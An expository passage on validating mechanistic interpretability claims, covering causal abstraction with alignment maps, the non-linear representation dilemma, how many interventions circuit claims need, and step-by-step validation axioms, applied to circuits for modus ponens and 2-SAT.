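An intervention can distinguish the table network from the matching network only if there are limits on what the analyst can count as a match signal. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under some assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there are no limits on the mapping.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on both have matching effects. Because a network may spread a variable over many neurons, researchers often use an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers stand for the algorithm's variables. To intervene on a variable, the researcher computes

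$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{original}})\ \text{with the variable's numbers taken from}\ \phi(h_{\text{other}})\big)$$

and lets the network continue from $h'$. In the simplest case $\phi$ changes nothing, and the researcher swaps neurons directly.

The table network, which has a separate unit for each of 650 prompts, shows how a flexible map can mislead. Suppose it also copies the prompt from layer to layer. An analyst could define a variable "match" that is on whenever any of the 650 units is on, then take its value from "if K then R" with "K" and insert it into "if B then T" with "G". In a network with a real match signal, this would change the output to T.

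No prompt produces the combination of "match", the rule "if B then T" and the fact "G", so the analyst can choose which activations $\phi^{-1}$ gives for it. The analyst could choose activations nearly the same as those for "if B then T" with "B", which make the network output T. If the analyst fills in every impossible combination this way, the table network passes every interchange test for a match signal it does not have, because the alignment map derives the conclusion from the rule.

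Sutter and colleagues prove that this works for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, however long, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to give every variable a place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
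- The network solves the task.

The proof covers only algorithms that solve the same task as the network, so an analyst cannot use it to match a network that reasons correctly to an algorithm that gives different answers.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Only countably many activation vectors can occur, because there are only countably many inputs, while a single real number has uncountably many possible values. A map can therefore turn each activation vector into a new list of numbers, each of which identifies the whole vector and so contains everything the algorithm needs. When an intervention combines numbers from different runs, the algorithm determines the correct output for each new combination, and the map assigns the combination an unused activation vector that produces that output. Such a vector is always available because uncountably many produce each output.

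This construction depends on numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer has. It also proves only that a suitable map exists, and the map could be far too complicated to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether training can produce flexible maps that work in practice.

### Matching algorithms to models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues first used a small MLP that receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether checking each pair for equality gives the same result. The algorithm checks both pairs and then compares the results. With linear maps, which rotate the activations, the match between the algorithm and the network became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the comparisons. With flexible non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were stored. The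 most flexible map reached more than 80% interchange accuracy even in a network with random weights.

They then used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence and outputs the other name. The two smallest models never learned the task, but flexible maps could still align them with the algorithm. The alignment was perfect in untrained models of every size.

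An untrained model cannot have learned to identify who receives the mango, so the map must have learned it. This result is more worrying in practice because the theorem assumes that the network solves the task and so does not cover these models.

But the flexible maps had limits. In the experiment with four vectors, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes the answer in one step. No map exceeded about 50% accuracy for it, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough. And a map trained for the Pythia task on one set of names had low accuracy on another set. If it had captured the variable the model uses, it should have worked for the new names too.

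### What linear maps gain and assume

A linear map applies the same rotation to every input, so it cannot assign a convenient activation to each impossible combination. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's own performance during training, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear map's accuracy is therefore much more informative about what the model had learned.

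The restriction to linear maps assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions, so that an analyst can recover it by rotating the activations. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information in other ways. If a linear search for a match signal fails, the signal may be absent or the model may store it non-linearly. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit that they cannot formally justify this.

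Most of the patches in the implication circuits copied an attention head's complete output without using a trained map, so their effects cannot come from an alignment map that solves the problem itself. The theorem matters more for an experiment that nobody has yet done on those circuits, a search for a match signal that transfers between arguments. Researchers who trained a map to find this signal would have to fit it on some letters and test it on others. They should also apply the same procedure to an untrained copy of the model, where it ought to fail.

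### Thirty networks with perfect accuracy

Even without a trained map, an experiment tests only some of the possible interventions. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a circuit.

They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state in six hidden units. The networks had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd, which amounts to applying exclusive "or" repeatedly. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

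To find the units that store the running result, He and colleagues ran each network on two different beginnings, copied the values of some hidden units from the second run into the first, and then continued the first sequence. Suppose the first beginning is 110, with an even number of ones, the second is 100, with an odd number, and the continuation is 010. The first sequence has three ones in total, so the normal answer is "odd". If the copied units carry the result from the second beginning, the answer should change to "even". The two beginnings and the continuation have three digits each, which gives 512 combinations, and He and colleagues tested every set of units on all of them.

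Circuit size was defined as the smallest number of units that gave the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four. The networks may all use the same algorithm, reversing a stored result at every 1, and differ only in how many units store it. Even so, the variation in size shows that perfect accuracy does not determine which parts a network uses.

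Circuit size also depends on the threshold. During training, one network's circuit shrank from four units to three when its best set of three units passed the 90% threshold, while the network's accuracy stayed at 100%.

The closer a set is to the threshold, the more interventions are necessary to establish which side it is on. He and colleagues prove that, for an error probability of $\alpha$, the average number must be at least

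$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*},$$

where $D^*$ measures how much information each trial gives against the nearest situation in which the claim is false. For one set with success rate $\mu$ and a threshold $\tau$, it is

$$D^* = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}.$$

With $\tau$ at 90% and $\alpha$ at 5%, this gives:

| True success rate | Distance from threshold | Minimum average number of interventions |
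|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4 points | about 290 |
| 91% | 1 point | about 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.1 points | about 540,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the distance requires about a hundred times the resources. He and colleagues' tests needed 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum.

The usual method is to measure many candidate sets on the same prompts and report any that exceed the threshold. This tends to pick sets that scored well on those prompts by chance. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

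Showing that a small set of heads is enough takes far fewer tests than showing that no smaller set is, because the first requires only one example and the second requires testing every smaller set. He et al. ran such tests on instruction-trained language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. Ruling out each head on its own took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. For recalling capital cities, at a threshold of 90%, a model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family needed exactly three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

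The 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B are one sufficient set, but a smaller or entirely different set may also be sufficient.

### Checking every step of an explanation

Measuring only the final answer leaves out whether the explanation describes the intermediate steps correctly. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that test these steps too. They treat the explanation as a program whose steps correspond to stages of the network. One translator turns the network's activations into the program's values, and another turns the values back into activations. The four axioms they tested are:

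| Axiom | What the researcher checks |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program, run from the start to a given step, reaches the same values as the network |
| Component equivalence | One step of the program, starting from the network's own values, gives the same result as that stage of the network |
| Prefix replaceability | The network gives the same answer when the program replaces all its stages up to that point |
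| Component replaceability | The network gives the same answer when the program replaces only that stage |

Each axiom allows a certain error rate, which the researcher estimates on new inputs. The prefix axioms are needed because small errors in individual steps can add up over the whole program.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins two letters with "or", and either letter may have a "not" before it. For example, "A or B" and "B or not C" are both true when A is true and B and C are false.

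The problem is closely related to modus ponens because "not A or B" is equivalent to "if A then B". B follows from "if A then B" and "A" if "not A or B", "A" and "not B" cannot all be true. A solver can show this by deriving B from the first two statements, which contradicts the third, or by checking that each of the four assignments to A and B makes at least one of the statements false.

The transformer has two layers and was 99.76% accurate on new formulas with ten clauses and up to five letters. In the first layer, the second letter of each clause attends mainly to itself and the letter before it, so the network represents the whole clause at that position. The second layer combines the clauses at the end of the prompt, where 34 MLP neurons determine the answer. Each neuron responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and strong activity in any one neuron makes the network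 answer "satisfiable".

The network therefore evaluates assignments, like someone filling in a truth table, rather than deriving one clause from others. This method is valid but does not use modus ponens. It is feasible for five letters, which have only 32 possible assignments, but thirty letters have more than a billion.

In the first layer, the program's clauses matched the network's on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two letters. Replacing the layer with the program changed at most 4.2% of answers. For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions. In the simpler one, a neuron switches on if any assignment from a certain set satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits of the estimated error rates:

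| Description of the neurons | Wrong values for the neurons | Changed answers when the program replaces the stages up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| Any assignment from a set | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A researcher who looked only at the final answers would choose the simpler description, even though it predicts the neurons' activity less accurately. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced the neurons with the program, they had to set the activity of each active neuron higher than the cut-off for "on" required. Without this adjustment, using the decision trees changed up to 24.9% of answers. The network must therefore use differences in the strength of activity, which both on-off descriptions omit.

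Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The axioms do not guarantee a unique explanation. The translators must also be simple, since a sufficiently flexible one could compute the program's values itself, just as a flexible alignment map can. The translators for the 2-SAT network are simple. They compare activations with an average vector for each clause and check whether neurons exceed a cut-off.

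### Which claims about modus ponens survive

Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity can identify a single explanation. They ask why one should reject a completely different circuit just because it has one more neuron. In their experiments, more than one circuit remained even when they kept only the sparsest. Simplicity is more useful as a restriction on alignment maps, where it prevents the map from performing the computation attributed to the network.

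Predicting the results of new interventions is a better test of an explanation. A researcher could fit a description of modus ponens using patches between a few arguments, then use it to predict the results of patches with new letters, reversed conditionals and different connectives. The flexible maps for the Pythia models failed when only the names changed. He and colleagues came closer to a proper forecast. They registered 223 claims about circuits, with their expected costs, before testing them, and confirmed 220.

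The prompts should also come from a different source. BERT relied partly on the number of rules when it solved forward-chaining problems, and an accurate description of that shortcut could satisfy all four axioms on problems from the same generator, even though the network was not reasoning by valid steps. Problems with different statistics would show whether the network still follows the same procedure and whether that procedure still gives valid answers.

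The difficulties affect some claims much more than others:

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A particular head affects the choice of premise | Yes, for the prompts and type of replacement in the experiment |
| A set of heads is enough to switch between two rules | Yes, even if other sets are also enough, provided the effect is well above the chosen threshold |
| These heads are the only circuit, or the smallest | Not without tests of the alternatives |
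| One mechanism applies modus ponens to arguments with any letters | It can, if a signal transfers between arguments with different letters without a map that could supply the conclusion |
| The network uses modus ponens and not the equivalent rule for "not A or B" | Not if the two descriptions differ only in their labels |

The claim about one general mechanism does not require a unique circuit. A network could contain two copies of the mechanism in different layers, or spread it over heads that also do other work. The transfer experiment would have to patch every active copy, because the answer might not change if one of them still carried the original signal.
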